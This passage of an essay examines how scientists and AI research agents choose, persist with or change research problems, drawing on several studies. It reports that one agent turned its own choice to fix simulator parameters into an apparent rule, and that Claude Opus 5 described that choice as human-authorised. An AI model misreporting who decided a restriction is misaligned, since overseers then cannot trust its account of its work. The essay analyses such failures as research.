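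In one case, an agent was choosing test questions for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The scoring program marked all 480 of the model's programming answers wrong. According to a note in the project's files, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, so the agent proposed trying a model with 2 billion parameters. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find suitable questions. An audit later found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text. The larger model's answers would have gone through the same broken scorer. Rescoring the original output turned up 70 correct answers, but the project still lacked questions at four of the difficulty levels it needed.

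Another agent was fitting a cloth simulator to recordings of real cloth. It had set four of the simulator's six adjustable parameters to zero and was searching only the other two. All ten of its best fits were in the same corner of the search range, which suggests that the true optimum lay outside it, but the agent proposed a finer search of the same range. The senior researcher pointed out that nobody had measured the four parameters as zero, and asked the agent to fit all six and compare the result with the old fit. The agent had chosen to fix the four parameters itself, then repeated that choice in every run until it looked like a rule. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested on this case, described the restriction as authorised by a human.

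### How the models did

Each model chose between the two plans, once with the project's files as they stood before the correction and once with only the plans. Choosing the researcher's plan counted as correct, so guessing would score 50%. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who had never seen the projects also took the test, with the files and an AI assistant. The table's first two score columns are for medium reasoning effort, and the last is each model's best result with the files in any of seven settings.

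| | With project files (%) | Plans only (%) | Best with files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 58.9 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1 | 46.8 | 37.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4 | not tested | |

When given the files, four of the five models did worse than guessing. The people's default assistant, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored lowest of all when working alone, so the people were not simply copying answers from a more accurate model.

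Every model did worse with the project's files than without them, although for GPT-6 Astra the difference could be due to chance. The files contain the agent's explanations as well as its data, and a model that relies on the explanations repeats the agent's mistake. Claude Opus 5 did this in the programming case, where it cited the note about the scorer as a reason to move to the larger model. Long files can also lower accuracy for other reasons, and Sun and colleagues didn't separate these effects. They also didn't test people without the files, so we don't know whether the explanations misled people too.

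More thinking didn't reliably help. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to reconsider, without hinting whether they had been right, the average score rose from 39.2% to 44.0%, but a second request lowered it to 42.3%. In the programming case, Claude Opus 5 first chose the larger model, switched after its reasoning raised doubts about the scorer, then returned to the larger model. An advisor who asks an agent "are you sure?" without adding new information may therefore do little to help.

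The scores don't measure how often these models make bad research decisions. Sun and colleagues collected 120 model responses to each candidate case and, with four exceptions, kept only cases where a minimum share of the responses favoured each plan. Suppose they had started with 1,000 corrections, of which the models always recognised 700, never recognised 50 and were inconsistent about 250. The test would contain only the 250, and a model that scored 40% on it would have been right about 800 of the original 1,000. If the models had instead always recognised 50 and never recognised 700, a model with the same score would have been right about only 150. The selection also makes the comparison with people harder to interpret, because it was based on disagreement among the models' responses and not among people's.

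The test also includes only decisions that a researcher corrected. The agents must have made many reasonable decisions that nobody corrected, and a model that approved every original plan would be right about all of those but score zero on this test.

The test also isn't good evidence that senior researchers know when to intervene. It counts the corrected plan as right, but usually nobody ran the original plan alongside it. The case writer also knew how each project had turned out, and left out interventions that it could not link to an error by the agent. Some of the corrected plans include hindsight. In the programming case, the senior researcher asked for better questions, but the corrected plan in the test also fixes a fault in the scorer that the audit found only later. The result does show that people new to a project could often pick the plan that its later history supported, and that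 most of these models could not.

### A supervisor that forbids changes of direction

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI agents an AI supervisor. Their system, Station, simulates a research community of six agents built on models from three companies. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. Du and Chung worried that, without a score to aim for, agents would drift towards easy questions and persuade themselves that these were important.

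The Supervisor, one of two added mechanisms, is an agent that approves research proposals and keeps each owner on the approved proposal for at least 60 ticks. It is instructed to refuse almost every request to change direction and to make the agent debug or try another version of the same idea. It can't run experiments or suggest topics, so it is nearly the opposite of kkanbu, the store of one researcher's preferences.

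The other mechanism is a periodic self-review. Every 50 ticks, each agent has to stop and assess its recent work as if it were an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes every review, so most agents are reviewed by a different model from the one they normally use. Some questions are about whether the agent has abandoned ideas after a few failures, and others are about whether it is stuck on a futile method.

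Du and Chung gave Station the research questions from three recent machine learning papers, without the papers' findings or internet access. They had already divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings, and they counted a finding as recovered only if the agents' final report stated it and supported it with evidence. On average, Station recovered 62.7% of the findings. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on the model.

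The other systems all had at least as much experiment time as Station, so the difference is impressive. But they used different mixtures of models and different ways of working, and supervision doesn't explain most of the gap. When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and the self-review, Station's score on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the other systems' 6% to 19%. They ran this comparison only three times, on that one task, and because they removed both mechanisms together, either one could have caused the whole drop.

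The agents had to find out whether a game-playing AI forms plans without having been taught to. Agents without the two mechanisms kept finding new signs of planning inside the AI but were less likely to use them to change its behaviour, which was the harder and more convincing test. They also stayed with a project for 55.5 ticks on average, compared with 67.0 for agents with the mechanisms. This fits the idea that agents need to persist to reach deeper results.

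Other results fit it less well. Across the three tasks, Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100, when an agent could have completed at most one 60-tick commitment. The next 200 ticks added only 1.5 percentage points. Du and Chung also report that 72% of self-reviews preceded experiments that deepened or checked the agent's current direction, but they don't report how often agents ran such experiments at other times.

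Persistence also helps little if the direction is poor. Du and Chung asked an author of the paper on planning to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they focused on minor details. This was one person's opinion, and leaving out the proposals that matched the paper probably removed some of the best. Even so, the Supervisor would not have stopped or redirected the weak ones, because it is instructed to approve most first proposals and then enforce them. An agent with a dull idea would have to work on it for 60 ticks.

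### When to persist and when to change course

The Supervisor makes agents persist, whereas the researchers in Sci∏vot mostly made them change course, partly because the agents had different problems. Station's agents choose their own topics and can always switch to an easier one. The agents that Sun and colleagues describe already had a topic, and their usual failure was to keep working without questioning an assumption. A rule against changing direction helps with the first problem but could make the second worse.

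The two approaches also apply to different things. In both the programming case and the cloth case, the researcher kept the project's question but changed how the agent was trying to answer it. The Supervisor likewise fixes the direction and encourages new attempts within it. One of Station's self-reviews led to a similar change. An agent had been analysing how the game-playing AI keeps track of walls and corridors, which had little to do with planning, and it switched to applying the same analysis to the boxes the AI has to push, which were relevant to planning.

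So an advisor often has good reason to keep pursuing a question while being willing to change the method. The pattern of failures helps show which method needs changing. If six attempts each fail differently, the laboratory is at least learning what goes wrong, and the seventh may work. If they all fail in the same way, like the ten cloth fits in one corner or the 480 zeros, the cause is probably something they have in common, and another attempt of the same kind will fail too.

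No general rule about the size of the next experiment seems to work either, since one of Sun and colleagues' cases called for a small test first and another for a longer run. In the first, an agent wanted to start a new measurement with 200 items in each condition, although a bug had already ruined an earlier full-size batch. The corrected plan began with 20. In the second, an agent planned to train three copies of a system for 1,000 steps each, which could only repeat a failure the agent had already seen. The corrected plan trained one copy for the full 8,000 steps before adding more. When given the project files, the models chose the corrected plan in only three of ten responses in the first case and four of ten in the second.

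Changing the question itself is a bigger step, and it is harder for a person than for an agent. A student has to learn a new literature and new techniques, and scientists who move to a new field tend to face a penalty for it. An agent can read the literature in an afternoon. A human advisor therefore has more reason to keep a student on a mediocre question than the Supervisor has to keep an agent on one, unless the agent would only switch to an easier question.

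Sometimes the advisor should end the work because the answer no longer matters. If another group publishes the drying gene, a good advisor will tell the student that week, even if the experiments are going well. The Supervisor, however, can release an agent early only when the work has become impossible, for example because essential software is missing.

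## Practice at choosing one's own problems

If an advisor decides how to narrow the question, which method to drop and when to stop, the student has little left to decide. The project may go well, but the student will one day have to make those decisions alone. Most scientists take on these decisions gradually. In the soil laboratory, a student might start by drying out a mutant that the advisor has picked, go on to choose which other genes to test, and years later open a laboratory to study drought recovery.

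### How responsibility passes to the student

In *Early career training and development of academic independence*, Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021) asked life scientists at Japanese universities which tasks they had been responsible for during their training. The table shows the percentage who recalled having major responsibility for each task.

| Task | As a doctoral student | As a first-time postdoc |
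|---|---|---|
| Setting the research subject | 46 | 58 |
| Forming the hypothesis | 68 | 76 |
| Writing the paper | 71 | 76 |

The true figures may be lower, because the same scientists reported giving their own students less responsibility than they remembered having. The researchers attributed this difference to bias in how people see themselves. Customs also vary between countries. An international survey the researchers cite found that 60% of academics in Japan had chosen their own doctoral topic, compared with 64% in the UK and 85% in the US.

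The biggest step is moving from a single project to a programme, a plan for connected research over several years. Sociologists interviewed 87 German researchers in plant biology, experimental physics and early modern history who had finished their doctorates two to nine years earlier. They concluded that forming a programme is itself a research process, because it takes time and materials and can fail.

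A plant biologist needs an object of study, such as a mutant or a family of proteins, that can support years of questions, and finds it by trial and error. One biologist spent about a year and a half looking at plants under a microscope, and none of the promising ones held up in the next generation. A physicist needs a theoretical idea and a design for an apparatus to test it, and usually develops them by combining techniques from the doctorate and the postdoc. A historian needs a question that the archives can answer, and one historian discovered after a year and a half that other scholars had exhausted the topic.

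These failures correct the choice of problem itself, and they come much sooner than the outcome of a whole programme would. They mostly concern feasibility, though. A search through the archives shows whether a question has an answer, but gives much less evidence of whether the answer would matter.

Young scientists' chances to search for their own research problems depended on how much time and equipment their group leader informally let them use. The type of position they held made no systematic difference. Plant biologists also needed permission to take their mutant or protein with them when they left. Some researchers who wanted an academic career never tried to form a research programme, and at least a few of them didn't know they needed one.

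Horlings and Gurney found that once physicists become professors, they keep a much more stable set of problem areas and lead the students and postdocs who work on them. The professors' choices then determine which problems those students and postdocs practise on.

### What freedom in training predicts

Advisors have a reason to keep these decisions for themselves. *Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) studied 162 professors and 791 of their doctoral students in Japanese life science laboratories. Students with more autonomy did worse in the short term but better in the long term. The short-term loss falls partly on the advisor, who generally gains nothing from the later success. An advisor who must renew a grant in two years may therefore prefer to assign the temperature survey.

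Some advisors get back what they put in, through their students' labour or the reputation that former students bring them. But Shibayama found that this typically happens when students have little room to explore, which makes the students' work less original.

The survey by Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama compares scientists who had major responsibility for the subject, hypothesis and writing during their doctorate with scientists who had none. The researchers estimate that the first group was 37% more likely to have reached associate professor and 8.2% more likely to have reached full professor. Responsibility as a postdoc made no detectable difference.

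However, responsibility did not predict original work, measured by whether a scientist's recent papers combined earlier knowledge in new ways. Scientists who had done unconventional research as doctoral students, on up-to-date, unorthodox or interdisciplinary topics, were 67% more likely to have published something original in the previous five years. The measure of unconventional research did not distinguish between topics assigned by an advisor and topics the student chose. These results do not fit well with the view that people learn to choose problems by choosing them. Early responsibility may mainly teach people to run a group, which universities reward with promotion.

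Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, come closer to measuring practice at problem choice. They asked 270 life scientists, apparently in the same survey, how they divided their time during training, and tracked their publications for 15 years after the doctorate. More time spent identifying and formulating questions predicted more novel work later, while more time spent producing results predicted less. Both associations lasted over ten years after the scientists moved to other topics, which suggests those who spent longer on their questions had learned something more general than the facts of one subject.

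Staying longer on the first topic went with more novel work up to a point, and with less beyond it, even on later topics. Mattsson and Shibayama think that people who stay too long get stuck in one way of seeing a field. But some people simply enjoy thinking about a question at length, and they might have written novel papers whatever their training. Novelty is also a poor measure of importance, since a combination of ideas can be new because nobody had a use for it.

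### Do abler students get more freedom?

Advisors presumably give more freedom to students they trust, and this alone could make freedom look useful. Suppose a department has 50 strong students and 50 average ones, and that 60% of the strong students and 20% of the average ones will succeed whether or not they have freedom. Advisors give freedom to 40 of the strong students and 10 of the average ones. Of the 50 students with freedom, 26 will succeed (52%), compared with 14 of the other 50 (28%). Freedom would appear to nearly double the chance of success.

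Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama tried to control for ability using how much each scientist had published before starting the doctorate. The link between responsibility and promotion remained, but publications from two years of master's work are weak evidence of ability.

Two other findings count against selection as the whole explanation. If advisors simply gave freedom to the best students, the students with more freedom should also have done better in the short term, but Shibayama found that they did worse. Strong students might, however, choose harder problems that take longer to produce results. Advisors also seem to copy their own training. Those who had major responsibility for their subject as doctoral students were 27% more likely to give a student the same responsibility than those who had none. So some of the variation in freedom seems to come from the advisor's past rather than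 the student's promise.

The survey has a second, possibly worse problem. Of the 1,546 Japanese doctoral graduates the researchers identified, only the 587 still in academic jobs by 2017 received the questionnaire. A student who received complete freedom, chose a hopeless problem and left science would not appear in the results. If freedom ruined some careers and improved others, this sample would show mainly the improvements.

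A better test would use changes of supervisor that have nothing to do with the student. For a doctoral thesis, Kikuchi and co-author Ryo Nakajima estimated the value of supervisors' guidance in a physics department by studying students and supervisors who were separated because the supervisor left. A similar study of autonomy could compare students who happened to move from a controlling supervisor to a permissive one with students who moved the other way.

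### How far to move from the advisor's topics

A student with some freedom to choose problems has to decide how far to move from the mentor's work. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of matched mentors, the more successful students tended to work on different topics from their mentors. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, found a limit to this pattern in more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They linked two papers if later papers cited both, and measured distance by the number of links between the student's papers and the mentor's. Students at a moderate distance had more citations over their careers than those who stayed very close or went very far. The pattern was the same when distance was measured by the meaning of the text.

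The students who did best also tended to begin in their mentor's secondary topics, on which the mentor had published relatively little, and then open up new ones. In the soil laboratory, a student might set aside the drying gene, start from the group's few experiments on mixed species, and work towards drought recovery.

Secondary topics may suit students because they offer some help from the mentor and little competition. In chemistry, about 37% of students earned more citations than their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics but fewer in the primary ones, while only about 2% did better in both. One of the German plant biologists had worked on two possible topics and based his programme on the one his group leader was less likely to pursue. His choice was sensible, but it was based more on competition than on which question was better.

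Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, and limited their statistical models to those with careers of at least 30 years. Like the Japanese survey, their study therefore misses students who worked independently and failed early. The models, which also include productivity and the mentor's citations, explain 16% to 20% of the variation in impact, so the distance that is best on average is a weak guide to what any one student should do.

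### Teaching people to choose

A few scientists teach problem choice directly instead of waiting for students to pick it up. Alon thinks a common mistake is to take the first problem that comes to mind. Newcomers to his laboratory may not commit to a problem for their first three months. They spend that time reading, discussing and planning, and a celebration marks the start of the research. He also asks mentors to find out what a student admires in science and what drew them to it, and to look for a project that fits. A student's second problem can be more ambitious than the first.

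Three months is a twelfth of a three-year project, so the rule would save as much time as it takes if it kept one in twelve newcomers from a three-year dead end, even if they learned nothing else in those months. That seems plausible, but Alon offers no figures on how his students' projects turned out. He also admits that not everyone can wait, especially with a grant deadline approaching.

Fischbach's course at Stanford encourages students to brainstorm for months. According to Stanford News, the course gives them prompts, such as asking how to improve an existing process, and warns them about traps, such as picking a problem because it is easy or joining a trend too late. Another trap is copying other people's process without developing their own, which is roughly how most scientists learn to choose. In the Night Science podcast episode *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree*,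 Fischbach also advises exploring several ideas before getting attached to one, deciding early which parts of a plan can change, and looking for an experiment that would quickly show whether to continue.

The evidence that the course works is Fischbach's own report that students value the slower pace. Mattsson and Shibayama's finding that time spent formulating questions predicted novel work gives some indirect support, but those scientists had not been through a course. Practice also needs feedback. ASEE Prism's *We're Teaching Problem-Solving All Wrong* makes this point about engineering students, who get little practice at making decisions because so many are already made for them in textbook problems. A course on problem choice lets students make those decisions, but the feedback during it can only be opinion, because the projects won't finish for years.

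A department could test Alon's rule cheaply by randomly assigning half of its new students to wait three months before committing to a problem. Outside scientists could then grade every student's chosen question without knowing who had waited, and after three years the department could count how many projects each group had abandoned.

AI assistants already have access to some of this teaching. Anthropic's *Scientific Problem Selection Skills* turns Fischbach and Walsh's framework into instructions for an assistant that talks a scientist through a new idea or a stalled project. An agent could load the same instructions, but that would not give it any practice at choosing problems.

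### Giving an agent the whole choice

Agents usually get no say over the question or complete control of it. In TasteVal, people set the problems and the models chose only the experiments. At the other extreme, Ko Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a system in which the agent picks its own question, carries out the study and writes the paper. (The sociologist who studied doable problems is Joan Fujimura.)

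The agent had the most freedom in the first of 13 development runs, when the instructions specified neither a field nor a way to choose a problem. It came up with two candidate problems, picked a version of a probability puzzle about shared birthdays, and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours.

Fujimura then revised the instructions after each run. They described the research area in only a sentence or two, but when Fujimura reworded that description, the agent's questions often changed a great deal, as in these three runs.

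| Area and audience in the instructions | Model | Most common subject of the candidates | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, for future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI behaviour and research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for people working in the field | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer systems (11 of 15) | A way of ranking retrieved documents |
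| Any field, with a suggestion to study societal problems using open data | GPT-6.1 Sol | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Measuring PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |

These comparisons were not controlled, because other parts of the instructions changed every time and sometimes the model did too. Fujimura also never tried removing the field without adding the suggestion about societal problems. Still, the run just before the drinking-water study used the same model in the same environment, and none of its 15 candidates concerned a societal problem. Seven were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, all related to the kinds of limits the agent itself was working under.

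This sensitivity isn't a fault in itself, since a student's choices also depend on what the advisor mentions. But a student who has worked on several projects usually keeps some preferences after changing advisors. In these runs, nearly everything about the subject depended on the latest wording.

For the main test, Fujimura settled on applying a new technology to a societal problem and ran the system five times. Each time, the agent wrote down the three most obvious questions, listed at least six recent technologies, and looked for people outside computer science who could now make a judgement they couldn't make before. It then wrote at least 12 more questions and checked each for faults, such as a result that follows from the definitions. A second model criticised the best five, and the agent made the final choice. These steps took between 33 and 72 minutes.

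All five runs produced a finished paper without research advice from people, but the questions were less impressive. The agents considered 77 candidates in nine areas of society and the environment, yet four of the five chosen studies used the same kind of satellite data. All five runs had listed AlphaEarth, one source of that data, although no run had access to another. Alon suggests that a question that keeps coming back for months is likely to make a good project. The recurrence of satellite data here is weaker evidence of promise, because separate runs of one model will keep returning to whatever the model and the procedure favour. The requirement for recent technology with public data also left the agents few well-documented options.

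In every run, the critic's comments changed how the agents made comparisons or measurements, but never which question they chose. Two outside AI models then reviewed each paper twice. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. They rated the questions a little above 3 out of 5 and mostly put the papers at or near workshop level. No human has graded the papers yet, but Fujimura also regards the choice of question as the weakest part of the system.

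The agents did not get better at choosing from one run to the next, because each started without any memory of the others. For the same reason, two consecutive development runs shared seven candidates. Fujimura used another agent's assessment of each run to revise the instructions, so it was mostly Fujimura who got practice at choosing problems from the 13 development runs.

### Harder tasks and wider responsibility

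A self-generated curriculum gives an agent harder tasks as it improves, but this may not give it the gradual progress that students get. The difficulty of the work and the responsibility for choosing problems can change independently. A student who measures the soil bacterium's growth at sixty temperatures instead of six has a harder task but still hasn't chosen anything. Choosing between the temperature survey and the drying gene takes no technical skill, but it determines what the student works on for the next two years.

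In Explorer-Zero, this division of responsibility never changes. Throughout training, the proposer invents every task within a world and a reward that people have fixed, and the solver completes harder and harder tasks without choosing any of them. An advisor, by contrast, can watch how a student handles a small decision before handing over a larger one. The solve rate can't guide that step, because a student who completes every assigned experiment may still choose problems badly.

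Developers could build the equivalent for agents. An agent would first choose experiments for a question someone else had set, then variations on the question, and finally new questions with a budget of its own. It would move up only when its choices beat a simple alternative, such as taking its own first idea. On current evidence, the best agents would pass the first stage where a clear score exists, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal. They might fail it where no score exists, since the agents in Kanke's test did not measurably improve on the experiment they wrote down first. The last stage would need someone to judge which questions were worth asking.

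There is also a case for skipping the stages. Advisors restrict students partly because a student can lose years to a bad choice. Each of Fujimura's runs took less than a day on a laptop, and the critic cost about two dollars. With runs that short and inexpensive, a developer could let an agent choose freely and make hundreds of poor choices. The agent would still need to find out which choices were poor and remember that in the next run.

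## Judgement by the wider research community

An agent that makes hundreds of choices that each take few resources still needs someone to tell it which ones were poor. For scientists, much of that judgement comes from people outside the laboratory, who usually have less stake in the project. They also know things the laboratory doesn't, such as that a rival group is six months ahead. Criticism and news of rivals can arrive in time to change a project, but it takes years to see whether other researchers use the result or ignore it.

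It is hard to measure how much outside feedback improves scientists' choice of problems, because scientists who get a lot of it also tend to have more money and better colleagues. A few studies avoid this difficulty by using chance events or random assignment. Most of them, however, measure what happened to a paper or proposal rather than what its author worked on next.

### A cancelled conference

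In late August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already complete, so it listed all the papers that the organisers had accepted but nobody could present. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used this list to estimate how a conference affects a paper's academic impact.

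They measured how citations changed between the papers from the 2009–2011 meetings and those from 2012. They then subtracted the change over the same years at a similar conference, the Midwest Political Science Association's, which went ahead as usual. The remainder is the effect of the cancellation, provided citations to the two conferences' papers would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The full dataset covers 29,142 papers.

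Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. The cancellation lowered that share by an estimated 5.7 percentage points, so about 20% would have been cited if the meeting had taken place. By then the cancellation had no statistically significant effect on a paper's chance of reaching five citations.

A conference could help a paper through what de Leon and McQuillin call maturation, where feedback helps the author improve and finish it, or through advertisement, where the talk may tell more people that it exists. Advertisement should bring citations mainly from people at the meeting, but papers from the cancelled meeting lost about the same proportion of citations from participants as from outsiders. They were also less likely to be online two years later, which suggests that some authors never finished them. Authors with little or moderate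 experience seem to have benefited because their papers improved, while established authors seem to have gained citations from the people in their own session.

None of this shows that the authors chose better problems afterwards. A follow-up with the same data found no sign that participants produced fewer papers after the cancellation, even adjusting for quality, but they were 16% less likely to co-author one with another participant. According to The Iceberg's *Lost in the Storm*, conferences also seem to match co-authors better, which leads to papers in higher-ranked journals. A new co-author may bring a new problem, so conferences probably influence what people work on. But one missed meeting is a small loss for someone who attends several a year, and a count of papers is weak evidence of whether their questions were good.

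### Grant reviewers and novel ideas

Grant reviewers judge a problem before anyone has done much work on it, and their verdicts often change what researchers work on next. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) note in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that the US National Institutes of Health fund fewer than one application in six, and that researchers drop between a third and a half of rejected projects and the lines of research they belong to. Reviewers' verdicts can also lead researchers to make worse choices.

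To find out what affects reviewers' verdicts, Boudreau and colleagues helped a US medical school run a competition for research proposals on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field to each review 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so closeness must have caused the difference. The researchers think this is because specialists notice more faults. The pattern doesn't fit rivalry or favouritism. If only the closest specialists had scored each proposal, its rank would have changed by more than 30 places on average. An applicant's result can therefore depend heavily on who is on the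 panel.

Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar amount, though a little novelty raised scores. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on expertise, because the researchers could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. They used several checks to rule out other explanations, but very novel proposals may in fact be worse on average. If they aren't, a scientist who learns from grant decisions will learn to be only slightly original. The soil laboratory might keep proposing genes like the drying gene because an unfamiliar approach to drought recovery never gets funded.

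Later use of a result can correct this bias, but slowly. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. According to Nesvisky's (2016) summary of the study, highly novel papers had less impact at first and more later. A young scientist whose unusual paper gets few citations in its first three years could easily conclude that the question was bad and drop it just before others take it up.

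### What journals catch and miss

Journal review comes too late to prevent an author from spending years on a poorly chosen problem. Reviewers can still improve the paper and tell the author that the question wasn't worth asking. There is better evidence that they improve papers than that they can judge which ones are valuable. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* cites studies in which manuscripts improved after review, but says there is scant data on whether reviews separate valuable articles from less valuable ones.

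Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tested this selection with 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. On average the journals chose sensibly. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower later got fewer citations, and those that editors rejected without review got fewer than those they sent out for review. But 808 of the manuscripts were eventually published somewhere, and the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without review.

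Rejection could reduce a paper's citations by pushing it into a less prominent journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* partly controls for this by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected papers received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper there. So rejection is informative about typical papers, but it seems least reliable for exceptional ones, which matter most to anyone trying to learn what a great problem looks like.

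These studies follow manuscripts, so they can't show whether authors chose better problems after a rejection. An author may not know what to change, because a paper can be rejected for its question, its experiments or its writing.

### Language models as reviewers

Agents can't wait four years for citations, and there are too few scientists to review everything agents propose. Developers therefore use language models as reviewers. A model costs little and can review a proposal before the work starts, but it must be able to reject bad ideas.

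Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench*, using 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The proposals left out the papers' results. The researchers labelled each proposal sound or weak based on the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores for the paper, and excluded papers with middling scores. Twelve models judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The table shows the average across models.

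| Instructions to the model | Weak proposals approved (%) | Sound proposals approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0 | 91.8 |
| Strict (call it weak unless clearly strong) | 19.9 | 36.2 |

The average model filters proposals poorly with either set of instructions. Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, of which 30 are sound (an invented figure). With the standard instructions, the average model approves about 28 of the sound proposals and 52 of the weak ones, so 35% of what it approves is sound. With the strict instructions, it approves 11 sound proposals and 14 weak ones. That raises the share to 44%, but the model now rejects nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. Results varied by model. Under the strict instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 72% of the weak proposals and approved 66% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected everything.

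The conference reviewers had seen complete papers with results, but the models had not, so some of the models' errors might have been unfair to count against them. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. The models did catch obvious faults. GPT-5.4's approval rate for 100 sound proposals fell from 77% to 1% when their experiments were replaced with ones that plainly didn't fit the hypotheses. The models more often missed subtler flaws, which an agent is also likely to miss in its own plans.

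Several newer generations of models released since then may do better. The test also covers only whether an experiment can answer its question, so the temperature survey would pass easily. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written paper reviews overemphasize technical validity and underemphasize novelty, compared with expert reviews.

### Judging which proposal matters more

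*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, came closer to testing judgement of worth. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It was 68% for the preferences they held strongly after the discussions. Persuasion between partners can't alone explain the higher figure, because Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Reviewers can't discover their own misreadings alone, but even a short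 conversation with another scientist can reveal them.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Human agreement on these pairs was an estimated 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and most models' results could be explained by chance. Fable 5's agreement was higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The 69% figure is more relevant to problem choice, because two proposals for the same question differ only in how they would answer it.

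Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers but can't show whether the researchers were right. *TastyBench* avoids relying on a few people's opinions by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

### When someone carries out the ideas

Human reviewers can also misjudge ideas, as they did in an earlier study when they rated a language model's research ideas above those of human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from that study to test the ratings. Each was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics, without knowing its source, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Reviewers who also didn't know the source then scored the finished projects. The table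 shows average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures, which erased the model's lead. The model's ideas finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

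The main reason seems to be that reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed it would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Once there were results, reviewers could see that the method barely beat a simple alternative, that it cost too much to run, or that the comparison left out an obvious rival. Six of the model's ideas also included studies with native speakers or other experts that were too expensive to carry out. Replacing these studies with automatic scoring made the projects weaker, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six ideas out.

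The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, so an agent that learned from reviewers' opinions of its proposals would mostly learn to write attractive proposals. Human applicants have this problem too, though a scientist who wins a grant with an attractive but unworkable idea then has to spend years on it.

The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and they came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a very old model by late 2026. The gap may be smaller for newer models. The weakness of judging ideas before anyone tries them is less likely to have gone away, because it affected the human reviewers.

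### The original authors as reviewers

The best outside judge of an answer may be someone who has spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a conference.

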